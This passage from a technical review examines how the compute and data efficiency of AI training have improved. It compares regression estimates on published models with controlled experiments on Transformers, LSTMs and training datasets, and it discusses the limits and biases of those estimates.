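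Hernandez and Brown use both directions in a single estimate. They define effective compute by how far 2012 methods would have to be scaled up to match the capabilities of 2018, but they get their multiplier of 25 for that period by scaling newer methods down to AlexNet's accuracy. They multiply it by a 300,000-fold increase in the compute used by the largest training runs, which gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They describe this estimate as speculative and think that 25 is probably too low for frontier systems. They suggest that an earlier game-playing algorithm, scaled up to play Go as well as AlphaGo, could easily have needed a thousand times as much compute.

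#### Compute used by other models

In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one, called the teacher. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of BERT, an earlier language model, while using 40 per cent fewer parameters and only 3 per cent of the training compute. The compute multiplier is about 33 if only DistilBERT's own training counts. But DistilBERT needed BERT as a teacher, and if BERT's training counts in full, the total is 103 per cent of the original compute and the multiplier falls just below 1. If ten such models shared the same teacher, each would account for 10 per cent of BERT's compute plus its own 3 per cent, for a multiplier of about 8. The same problem of how to count the larger model's compute arises when it writes synthetic text to train a smaller one.

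How to count distilled models depends on what a forecaster wants to know. Distillation saves most of the compute for a company that can use an existing teacher model. But a company at the frontier has no better model to imitate, and Epoch AI points out that distillation doesn't help its largest training run reach higher capabilities. Including distilled models in a trend therefore exaggerates how quickly the frontier can advance with fixed compute.

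Counts of compute and samples both usually leave out the work of developing a method. EfficientNet came partly from an automated search over many designs, and OpenAI notes that such searches widen the gap between the compute used in the final training run and the total compute used. Dorner reports that retraining OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2, with its final design took less than a third as long as the original training, during which OpenAI repeatedly changed the network.

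### When one measure can stand in for the other

A compute figure is a reasonable guide to data efficiency when data is plentiful, the number of tokens per parameter stays the same, and the quality of the data doesn't change. Even then the two multipliers are not equal. If r is the number of tokens per parameter, then N = D/r and

C ≈ 6D²/r

With r fixed, compute grows with the square of the number of tokens. A compute multiplier of 4 therefore corresponds to a data multiplier of 2. If r changes, the relation becomes

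data multiplier = √(compute multiplier × old r / new r)

The change from Gopher to Chinchilla is a case where r was not stable. Gopher had about one token per parameter and Chinchilla had 20. With the refitted constants, a model with Chinchilla's ratio would match Gopher's predicted loss with about 46 billion parameters and 910 billion tokens. That is half of Gopher's compute but three times its text, so the compute multiplier is 2 and the data multiplier is about a third. Anyone using the compute multiplier as a proxy would conclude that data efficiency rose, when it fell.

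When data is scarce, developers have a reason to use more compute on each example, and the two measures can again move in opposite directions. Dorner describes how researchers adapted Rainbow, a 2017 algorithm for playing Atari games, to learn from very few samples. They raised its sample efficiency by more than a factor of ten, mostly by updating the network more often for each new sample. One study reported using 32 times as much compute per sample. If a tenfold saving in samples required that much compute per sample, total compute would rise about threefold. The algorithm would then score worse on a compute index, although it could be much more useful for training a robot.

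Better data can raise both multipliers without any improvement in the learning algorithm. Ho and colleagues mention that training on textbook-quality examples can make much smaller datasets sufficient. A model trained this way may need less text and less compute to pass a test on the subjects the textbooks cover. But the same algorithm would learn no faster from a factory's maintenance records, for which no textbook exists.

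## Estimates from records of published models

Most estimates of how fast efficiency improves come from records of published models' release dates, performance and training budgets. Ho and colleagues (2024) found that the compute needed to train a language model to a fixed performance halved about every eight months, and that nearly all of the gain came from better data efficiency. Later studies also find fast gains in compute efficiency, often faster than this. The finding about data efficiency is much less certain, because assuming that the whole gain came from parameter efficiency fits the same records almost as well.

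### Two methods

One method is to pick a narrow range of test scores to represent a level of capability, find the models that reached it with the least compute at each date, and draw a line through them to measure how quickly that amount of compute fell. If the lowest amount was 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023 and 10²³ FLOP in 2025, the efficiency multiplier is √10 a year, or about 3.2.

Each line is usually fitted to only a handful of models, so one unusual model can greatly change the result. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took about a fifth of the compute to train. A line through these two models implies that compute efficiency grows by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, each year. When Ho and colleagues tried this method at the performance levels of three older language models, they got halving times of 14.9 months for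 Megatron-LM, 5.9 months for GPT-2 and 6.9 months for Gopher.

The other approach is to use regression to fit a scaling law, such as the Chinchilla formula, to all the models at once, with an added yearly trend for better methods. This uses models at every level of performance, but the researcher has to assume that the formula is right and, usually, that all developers' methods improve at the same steady rate.

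### The 2024 regression, step by step

Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and tested 25 of them themselves. They could use 231 of these, dating from 2012 to 2023, for which they knew the publication date, number of parameters, training dataset size and loss on one of three standard collections of English text. Two of these collections consist of Wikipedia articles.

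They fitted this formula to the losses:

L = (A/N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

This is the Chinchilla formula with two changes. As the year Y advances, the parameter term shrinks at rate a and the data term at rate b. The formula also omits E, the loss of a perfect predictor, which the team could not estimate reliably from its data. D is the dataset size, so a token counts once however many times the model trained on it.

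The rates a and b describe how quickly the terms shrink, and the next step converts them into savings. Multiplying the text by k divides the data term by k^β. A data term that shrinks at rate b therefore has the same effect as a dataset growing at rate b/β. The growth rates of effective data and effective parameters are

g_D = b/β and g_N = a/α

and effective compute grows at the sum of the two, g_C = g_N + g_D. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the growth rate. The best-fitting values give these results:

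| | Rate at which the term shrinks | Exponent | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective parameters | 0.004 | 0.068 | 0.06 | 12 years |
| Effective data | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.90 | 9.2 months |
| Effective compute | | | 0.96 | 8.7 months |

The team repeated the fit on 100 random resamples of the models to estimate its uncertainty. The median doubling time for effective compute was 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to growth by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.4.

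They also tried about 90 versions of the regression and compared them by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the others. The ten best versions together gave a median of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Adding E back gave 8.8 months. Counting repeated passes over the text changed the estimate more, to 3.5 months when the team dropped models whose number of passes was unknown and to 9.1 months when it assumed a single pass for those models. Epoch AI has since rerun the analysis on updated data, and its central estimate is a factor of about 3 a year, with a range of 1.5 to 64.

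If the trend held from 2014 to 2023, better methods had the same effect by the end as increasing compute about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues are cautious about this figure because no models in their dataset show a gain of even 10,000-fold. They estimate that the transformer, the network design that most language models have used since 2018, accounts for a 7.2-fold gain (interval 3.3 to 45.7), or nearly two years of progress.

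### How much of the gain came from data efficiency

The growth rates in the table imply that data efficiency accounts for 94 per cent of the gain in compute efficiency. Ho and colleagues also calculated how much each factor contributed to the improvement between particular models. A factor's contribution depends on when it is added to the calculation. For example, more text and better data efficiency both shrink the data term, so the one added second has less left to shrink. They therefore used Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every possible order.

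| Comparison | More parameters | More text | Parameter efficiency | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 recurrent network to 2016 LSTM | 12.7% | 46.5% | 4.9% | 35.9% |
| 2012 recurrent network to Gopher (2021) | 48.4% | 29.8% | 2.5% | 19.3% |
| 2018 transformer to Gopher (2021) | 56.1% | 31.1% | 1.5% | 11.3% |

Larger budgets explain most of the improvement up to Gopher. Of the improvement that comes from efficiency, data efficiency contributes about seven or eight times as much as parameter efficiency. The same is true of all twelve pairs of models in the study, but these comparisons are not independent evidence because they all use the same fitted values of a and b. If those values are wrong, all twelve comparisons are wrong in the same way.

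There are good reasons to doubt the separate estimates of a and b, the yearly rates at which better methods shrink the parameter term P and the data term Q. Together, these improvements lower the loss by roughly aP + bQ in a year. If P and Q are about the same size, the loss depends on a + b and hardly at all on how that total is split. In the fitted formula, P is about 2.5 for the smallest model and Q is about 2.2 for the smallest dataset. Across the resamples, a tended to be high when b was low, and neither rate alone was significantly different from zero.

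If a and b were swapped, the parameter term would shrink at 0.036 a year and the data term at 0.004. With the same exponents, effective parameters would grow at 0.53 a year and effective data at 0.10, so data efficiency would account for only 16 per cent of the gain. Effective compute would double every 13 months, still within the published interval.

The team's own tests show how little the records favour one division over another. Some versions of the regression allowed progress in only one of the two terms. These are their average squared errors in predicting the loss of an omitted model, using the best setting for each version:

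| Where the regression allows progress | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Parameters and data, at separate rates | 0.0486 |
| Data only | 0.0487 |
| Both terms shrinking at one common rate | 0.0490 |
| Parameters only | 0.0493 |
| Neither | 0.0631 |

Leaving out progress makes the predictions clearly worse, so the records are good evidence that methods improved. But assuming that all of the improvement was in parameter efficiency predicts these losses almost as well as assuming that it was all in data efficiency. In one of the versions that count repeated passes, the best-fitting values imply that parameter efficiency fell by 40 per cent a year while data efficiency rose 23-fold. In the Epoch AI newsletter, Ho has since described the division between the two as weak evidence.

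### Image recognition

In 2022, Erdil and Besiroglu had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about image classifiers. They modelled accuracy on ImageNet as the product of two S-shaped curves, one for effective compute and one for effective data. Better algorithms multiplied effective compute by about 2.7 a year and effective data by about 1.5. They estimate that effective compute doubles every nine months, with an interval of four to 25 months.

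"Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision" uses Shapley values to divide the improvement between models among its sources. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, compute-augmenting progress (algorithms that make better use of compute) explains 59.7 per cent of the improvement, and data-augmenting progress (algorithms that make better use of data) explains 5.2 per cent. Across the paper's eleven comparisons, compute-augmenting progress makes up between 80 and 92 per cent of all algorithmic progress.

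The two studies do not divide progress in the same way, however. Ho and colleagues split it between parameters and data, while Erdil and Besiroglu split it between total training compute and data. Compute already includes data, since a model that trains on fewer images also performs fewer operations. The same improvement can therefore look different in each study:

| A new method reaches the same performance with | Multipliers in the language study | Multipliers in the image study |
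|---|---|---|
| Half the parameters | Parameters 2, data 1 | Compute 2, data 1 |
| Half the data and a model of the same size | Parameters 1, data 2 | Compute 2, data 2 |
| Half as many passes over the same data | Parameters 1, data 1 | Compute 2, data 1 |

In the image study, improving data efficiency alone at a fixed model size raises both multipliers. Making fewer passes over the training data also raises the compute multiplier there, but has no effect in the main language study, which does not count passes. Image classifiers often train for dozens of passes, so reducing them could account for a substantial part of the gain in compute efficiency.

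Subtracting the growth of effective data from the growth of effective compute converts the image results to the other scheme. This leaves 1.01 − 0.38 = 0.63 a year, which is the growth in parameter efficiency plus the saving from fewer passes. On that scheme, data efficiency accounts for 37 per cent of the gain in compute efficiency in image recognition, compared with 94 per cent in language.

That is still a large difference, but neither study measured data efficiency precisely enough to establish it. The interval for the growth of effective data in images runs from −0.47 to 1.34, which includes both no gain and a gain as large as the improvement in compute efficiency. Erdil and Besiroglu had a small sample, so they had to add assumptions about plausible values to get sensible estimates for data. The two studies agree fairly well on the halving time for compute and do not contradict each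 other on data.

### Reinforcement learning

Counting samples directly avoids having to divide up a total. Dorner did this for reinforcement learning by reading published training curves, which plot a system's score against the amount of experience it has had. The curves show how many samples an algorithm needed to reach each score, so no scaling law is necessary.

| Task | Doubling time of sample efficiency | Multiplier per year |
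|---|---|---|
| Atari video games | 10 to 18 months | 1.6 to 2.3 |
| Controlling simulated bodies from exact positions and speeds | 5 to 24 months | 1.4 to 5.3 |
| Controlling simulated bodies from images | 4 to 9 months | 2.5 to 8 |

Ho and colleagues quote a narrower range of 5 to 18 months for the same study. Rates differ so much between tasks that a single figure for reinforcement learning would mean little. The results show that data efficiency can improve several-fold within a few years when researchers work on it deliberately. They are weaker evidence about text, because the algorithms Dorner studied learned one game or one movement at a time, while a language model learns from a large and varied collection of text.

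### Newer estimates of compute efficiency

Loss on Wikipedia articles is a poor measure of how well recent models do what they are built for, so newer studies use tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. However, no single test covers many years of progress, because weak models score close to zero on hard tests and strong models score close to 100 per cent on easy ones.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests to estimate each model's capability and each test's difficulty on one common scale. A model is expected to score 50 per cent on a test whose difficulty equals its capability, and its expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year.

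Much of that gain came from larger compute budgets. Separating their effect from software progress requires an estimate of how much capability rises with compute when the methods stay the same. The researchers based this estimate mainly on 12 models in Meta's Llama families, and the result is very sensitive to it. Suppose capability at fixed compute rises by 0.4 units a year. If ten times more compute raises capability by 0.5 units, a year of software progress is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^0.8, or about 6.3. If ten times more compute raises capability by only 0.25 units, the same progress is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^1.6, or about 40.

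Epoch AI has compiled the results of this study and others:

| Estimate | Method | Multiplier per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Regression | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Regression | 3 | 2 to 40 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main estimate | Capability at fixed compute | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, alternative | Ordinary regression | 20 | 7 to 40 |
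| Ho, Denain and colleagues, direct | Lines through models | 10 | 2 to 400 |
| Scher, 2025 | Lines through models | 16 | 2 to 200, around a final judgement of 20 |

Scher's figure of 16 is the median across lines for several capability levels. A weighted average of the same lines gives about 60, which is higher because a few lines are very steep, including one that implies a multiplier of 30,000 a year.

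Scher measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. A developer who is catching up already knows that the goal is achievable and can learn from the stronger model, for example through distillation. A catch-up rate of 16× or 60× a year therefore indicates how soon rivals will match a capability using less compute, but it probably overestimates how much further the leading developer would get with a fixed amount of compute.

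Ho's own best guess, in the Epoch AI newsletter of February 2026, is a gain of about 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. The estimate covers post-training as well as the initial training on text, which partly explains why it is higher than the 2024 figure. Ho supports a rate of several times a year with a simpler comparison. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on a test of general knowledge, which implies a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. Epoch AI's collection of work on software progress, which runs to September 2026, lists no later estimate of the yearly rate.

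Ho finds it hard to believe that better algorithms alone could improve compute efficiency by a factor of 10 a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as compute-efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet their designs are fairly similar. Ho thinks much of the difference comes from better training data and from methods that save more compute in larger models.

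A forecaster can also learn almost nothing about data efficiency from the newer studies, because they use training compute, test scores and release dates but not the amount of training text. The estimate that compute efficiency improves tenfold a year is compatible with data efficiency that improves tenfold, stays the same or gets worse.

### Selection bias

Regressions on published models have a further problem, which *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) describes for the 2024 study. The regression assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms in a given year, but some have better algorithms than others, and developers choose their budgets knowing how good their own algorithms are.

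This can distort the result. Suppose, for example, that only the amount of text limits performance, so that the loss depends on effective data, the number of tokens times algorithm quality. Each year, algorithm quality doubles and every developer uses four times as much text. Developer A has the better algorithms and uses less text.

| Year | Developer | Tokens | Quality of algorithm | Effective data |
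|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 100 billion | 4 | 400 billion |
| 1 | B | 1,600 billion | 1 | 1,600 billion |
| 2 | A | 400 billion | 8 | 3,200 billion |
| 2 | B | 6,400 billion | 2 | 12,800 billion |

A researcher knows the number of tokens and the losses, but not the quality of the algorithms. Each year, B uses 16 times as much text as A but has only four times as much effective data. The researcher concludes that quadrupling the amount of text only doubles the effective data.

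Each developer's text grows fourfold between the two years, which by this reckoning explains a twofold improvement. The actual improvement is eightfold. The researcher attributes the remaining factor of four to better algorithms, and calculates that getting it from more text alone would have taken 16 times as much text. The researcher therefore estimates that data efficiency grows 16-fold a year, when it actually doubles.

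The error can also go the other way. Suppose B had the better algorithms in the first year, with a quality of 4 to A's 1. B would then have 64 times as much effective data as A from 16 times as much text. The researcher would think that text was extremely useful, attribute the whole improvement from one year to the next to the extra text, and estimate that algorithms had not improved at all.

Whitfill proves that the bias has this pattern under mild conditions and argues that it could go in either direction. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, which would make estimates of progress too low. But a company with better algorithms may need less text to stay ahead, which would make the estimates too high. Whitfill ran simulations with the actual dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study and a true growth rate of 45 per cent a year. A correlation of 0.5 between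 dataset size and quality produced an estimate of 16.5 per cent, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93 per cent. These estimates depend on how much quality varies between developers, which Whitfill had to assume.

Whitfill also roughly estimates the actual bias. Experiments that keep the algorithm fixed give an exponent β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues got about 0.04. Since g_D = b/β, a β nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast.

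This inference holds only if b is correct and β is wrong, and there is another explanation for the small exponent. The experimental value comes from a formula that includes E, which the 2024 regression leaves out. Without E, two terms that shrink towards zero have to account for the whole loss, so the loss appears to respond only slightly to any input. That lowers b and β by about the same proportion and leaves their ratio roughly unchanged. Ho and colleagues doubt that this explains the gap, because adding E barely changed their exponents. But their fit put E at almost exactly zero, so the check was weak. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first pass and notes that the exponents could differ for many other reasons. The direction and size of the bias in the 2024 estimate are still unknown.

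### What published records cannot identify

The 2024 regression can't separate better data from better use of data, and Ho and colleagues cite an experiment that suggests how much this could matter. Including Wikipedia and other high-quality sources in a training set of fixed size cut the perplexity of a model with 1.3 billion parameters on Wikipedia articles from 8.27 to 5.59. The algorithm was the same in both cases, but the training set with Wikipedia had more text that resembled the test. Perplexity is e^L, and a year of measured progress lowers it by about 10 per cent, so the change in training text lowered perplexity as much as almost four years of progress.

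Many of the early models trained only on the small training set that came with the test, while most of the later ones trained on large collections of text from the web. Any effect of this change on the loss becomes part of the yearly trend. So does any effect of longer contexts, which let newer models use more of the preceding text when they predict a token. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the reduction in loss from longer contexts was 10 to 60 per cent as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress. Newer studies face a similar difficulty when developers train models specifically to do well on popular tests.

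The most important limitation of these records for measuring data efficiency is that they show only how much text developers used, which may be more than they needed. A company with plenty of web text has no reason to test whether a larger model, trained with more passes over a tenth of the text, would reach the same loss. Its published model is therefore little evidence of what its algorithms could do with scarce text and abundant compute.

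## Experiments that compare recipes at equal compute

Published models differ in design, training text and budget, so comparing them can't show which difference produced a gain. An experiment can hold some of these factors fixed. A researcher trains models with an old recipe and a new one under the same conditions and measures how much compute each recipe needs to reach the same performance. At the small scales where researchers can run these experiments, better language-model algorithms save much less compute than the observational trends imply. The rest of the trend may come from algorithms that help large models more than small ones, or from better training text.

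### Image classifiers from 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown measured the 44-fold reduction in the compute needed to match AlexNet through an early experiment of this kind. They trained most of the networks themselves, using public code and standard settings. Over the same seven years, Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, would have made computation about 11 times cheaper.

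The table divides the gain of each record-holder over AlexNet into fewer passes and less compute per pass.

| Network | Year | Reduction in passes | Reduction in compute per pass | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

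Total efficiency rises steadily, but compute per pass over the training data and the number of passes change unevenly. GoogLeNet used 2.6 times as much compute per pass as AlexNet but needed only one-eleventh as many passes. EfficientNet-b0 used almost three times as much compute per pass as ShuffleNet v2 but needed only about a fifth as many passes. The totals alone don't show whether a gain came from fewer passes or from less compute per pass.

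All these networks learned from the same images, so none of the gain came from better data. Language models have no dataset like ImageNet that developers have used for a decade, so it is harder to isolate the contribution of algorithms.

OpenAI reports faster rates for other tasks. In translation, a Transformer surpassed a three-year-old system with 61 times less compute, and a year after AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero played Go equally well with an eighth of the compute. These comparisons start from systems that had only just achieved something new. OpenAI suggests that developers often use a lot of compute to reach a capability and then find ways to use less, so the rate just after a breakthrough may not last. The gain also depends on which system is the starting point. On a harder translation target, a larger Transformer needed only 9 times less compute than a system from 2016.

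### Testing one component at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which algorithms could explain the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' trend implies for language models between 2012 and 2023. They trained a very small Transformer, with 3.6 million parameters, and replaced one modern component at a time with an older one. They then measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. These are the results in the current version of the paper:

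| Component | Modern version | Older version | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function, applied to signals inside the network | SwiGLU | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Information about the order of tokens | Rotary encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| Normalisation, which keeps signals at a stable size | Before each layer | After each layer | 1.87 |
| Schedule for the size of each adjustment to the parameters | Cosine decay | Earlier schedules | Under 1.05 |
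| Optimiser, the rule for adjusting the parameters | AdamW | SGD | 1.67 |

These gains don't multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues replaced the activation function, encoding, normalisation and schedule together, the combined multiplier was 1.33, although the separate results predicted 3.55. They suspect that components work best alongside others from the same period, so that an old component does more damage in a modern model than it did in its original one. The 1.33 figure is uncertain because it comes from lines fitted to several model sizes, and individual training runs give 2.7. Both figures are below 3.55, so a forecaster who multiplies the gains from separate papers will overestimate progress. Gundlach and colleagues also found that papers introducing a new technique tend to report larger gains than later independent tests.

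They then compared their modern Transformer with an LSTM, the network type most language models used before 2018. An LSTM processes a text one token at a time and keeps a compressed record of earlier tokens, while a Transformer can directly access any earlier token in its context. At a loss of 5.3, which the Transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the whole change from LSTM to modern Transformer increases compute efficiency by a factor of 7.9.

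Gundlach and colleagues added estimates from other studies for improvements they did not test. They used factors of about 3 for better datasets, 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and 2 for mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network processes each token. Together with the improvements they tested, these give a total factor of about 76, which is about 1/290 of 22,000.

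### Loss curves with different slopes

A multiplier measured at 10¹⁵ FLOP applies to larger runs only if the new algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, the largest with 29 million and 20.5 million parameters respectively, and fitted a curve to the best losses of each:

Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2/C^0.093

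LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7/C^0.067

Here 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can avoid. Each formula gives a straight line when the remaining loss is plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, and the horizontal distance between the lines gives the compute multiplier. The Transformer's line is steeper, so the multiplier grows with compute, whereas it would be constant if the lines were parallel. This kind of improvement is called scale-dependent.

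To match the Transformer's loss, the LSTM needs compute proportional to the Transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. The multiplier therefore grows as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.39, or about sixfold for each hundredfold increase.

| Compute used by the Transformer | Compute an LSTM needs for the same loss | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP | 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | 6 |
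| 10¹⁷ FLOP | 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 37 |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2 × 10²¹ FLOP | 220 |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,300 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7,900 |

These multipliers are approximate because they use the rounded constants. Gundlach and colleagues calculate a total gain of 3,360 times at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the scale of the largest runs they consider for 2023, or about 2.1 times a year since 2012. The change from LSTMs to Transformers contributes a factor of 352. Correcting the balance between parameters and tokens contributes 3.7, and improvements that don't depend on scale contribute 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, the change to Transformers accounts for 72 per cent of the total.

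The correction of 3.7 comes from a calculation, not an experiment. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any extra compute for larger models, advice that the Chinchilla study replaced in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the Chinchilla formula is correct and use it to work out how much compute the earlier advice wasted. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the 2020 rule gives a model with about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. By the Chinchilla formula, a model with 3.2 billion parameters trained on about 180 billion tokens reaches the same loss with 3.7 times less compute but more than four times as much text, the same trade-off as in the change from Gopher to Chinchilla.

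### How far to trust the extrapolation

The LSTM runs all used less than about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so every row of the table above except the first requires extrapolation for the LSTM. The estimate for 2023 extends the curves by more than five orders of magnitude. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho calls this extrapolation heroic and points out that the degree of scale dependence might change with scale.

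A small error in either slope produces a large error in the multiplier. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by keeping the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP and changing the difference between the slopes by 25 per cent in each direction. The estimated total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. Their revision of the paper also suggests that the estimate is uncertain, since the original version, from November 2025, put the gain up to 2023 at 6,930, twice the current figure. Epoch AI read a gain of more than 20,000 at 10²³ FLOP from the curves in that version.

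The statistical error in the fitted slopes is at most 0.001, but this only shows that the runs lie close to a line, and better settings could have produced a different line. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers, while very few have tried to scale up LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that more careful tuning at every size might improve the LSTM's slope. Tuning has changed a similar comparison before. Researchers long thought SGD, the older optimiser in their tests, was much worse than Adam for Transformers, until others found that small batches of training examples and the right settings removed most of the difference.

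Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of speech models that also suggests Transformers benefit more from scale, since they had a steeper slope than LSTMs. But they also cite a translation study in which loss fell at about the same rate with more data for Transformers as for a hybrid of the two designs. If that holds for language models in general, the Transformer's growing advantage may come mostly from better use of parameters or compute, rather than from learning more from the same amount of text.

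A University of Chicago team reports a similar pattern in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, based on a literature review and small experiments. The largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. Such algorithms may seem to help little, or even hurt performance, in small experiments, so a shortage of compute could delay their discovery as well as limit their benefits.

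### When a single change looks like steady progress

Scale dependence also complicates yearly rates of progress. Suppose developers switched from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018, made no further improvements, and trained larger models every year. By the fitted curves, increasing training compute from 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP would raise the multiplier over LSTMs from about 220 to 1,300. An index based on LSTMs would therefore show years of rapid progress even though the algorithm hadn't changed since the switch.

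Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts Transformers of increasing size. The models' compute efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but against ordinary Transformers they have a constant advantage of about a factor of 2, so the growth rate is zero. Anyone who extends the first rate into the future is assuming that compute budgets will keep growing, since that part of the measured progress stops if budgets stop growing.

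Steven Byrnes builds on this in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He estimates that, apart from the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, changes to architectures, optimisers and other parts of the learning algorithm have improved compute efficiency by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. He allows a factor of up to 3 for mixture-of-experts models, 1.5 for the small changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2 for everything they left out. The last figure is a guess, and Byrnes stresses that he has no experience of training language models. One commenter lists more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that the experiments did not cover, including the Muon optimiser, which the commenter credits with a factor of about 2 by itself.

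Byrnes attributes much of Ho and colleagues' measured rate to the growing advantage of Transformers at larger scales. Another commenter doubts that this would distort their regression, which includes many models of different sizes from after 2018. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the regression should show no progress. The commenter concedes that the records are noisy, because newer models also tended to use more compute.

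Byrnes also questions a rate of about 4 times a year that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in 2025, which would compound to about 16,000 times over seven years. Byrnes thinks Amodei may be counting some improvements twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, but because they are difficult to connect, the share of their maximum speed that it can use falls from 60 to 40 per cent. If its engineers then restore the share to 60 per cent, the larger cluster runs 1.5 times faster. But a forecaster who already counts all the extra chips at 60 per cent should not multiply by another 1.5 for software. Published figures are consistent with engineers recovering lost speed in this way. Large training runs reached about 30 per cent of maximum speed in 2019 and between 38 and 55 per cent in 2024, less than a twofold improvement.

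Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, faster code for 2.5 and better data for 8. These multiply to 600, but only the hardware figure comes from a measured trend. The comparison is consistent with his account, but it would fit equally well if the factors for algorithms and data were swapped.

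### Separating better text from better algorithms

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in August 2025 that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is better data. In his view, developers have moved from largely unfiltered web pages to text selected or written to teach the skills they care about, many of which tests also measure. He points out that Qwen3, a 2025 model, has almost the same architecture as Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. He notes that AI companies spend heavily on data, with two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each earning about $1 billion a year.

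This evidence is suggestive but can't separate the causes. Qwen3's training set was larger as well as better, and companies' spending on data shows only that they expect it to help. The same problem affects a comparison in the comments on Byrnes's essay, where a reader notes that Gopher, from 2021, matched two later families of models on a common-sense test with roughly a tenth of the compute. The reader takes this as evidence of better algorithms, but Byrnes replies that Gopher's training set contained about 20 times as much text from books.

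Millidge proposed an experiment to test his argument. Researchers would train models with a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe, using each recipe separately on 2022 data and on 2025 data, with the same compute for every run. If the data mattered more than the recipe, the old recipe with the new data would do better than the new recipe with the old data.

Patel and Han ran a similar experiment in September 2026, with seven recipes and seven public datasets from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a collection of pages that a trained classifier picked as useful from a much larger set. Each training run used between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. In the compute comparison, they looked for the best balance between parameters and tokens for each pairing of recipe and dataset.

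The experiments compared models by their average score on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice. Losses could not be compared across models trained on different datasets, because a model more easily predicts text that resembles its training text. The table gives the reduction in the compute needed to match the 2019 baseline at 10¹⁹ FLOP, with ranges of one standard error for the yearly figures.

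| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total multiplier | Multiplier per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer data | 12.0 | 1.51 | 1.45 to 1.57 |
| Newer recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 | 1.19 to 1.29 |
| Both together | About 15 | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 |

The measured joint rate of 1.57 a year compounds to only about 15 over six years. Multiplying the separate gains gives 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44, which is equivalent to 1.88 a year, so a forecaster who does this will overestimate the total gain almost threefold. Data contributes more than the recipe in either order. Once a developer has the 2025 data, the 2025 recipe adds a factor of only about 1.25. If the developer adopts the recipe first, the data still adds a factor of about 4.

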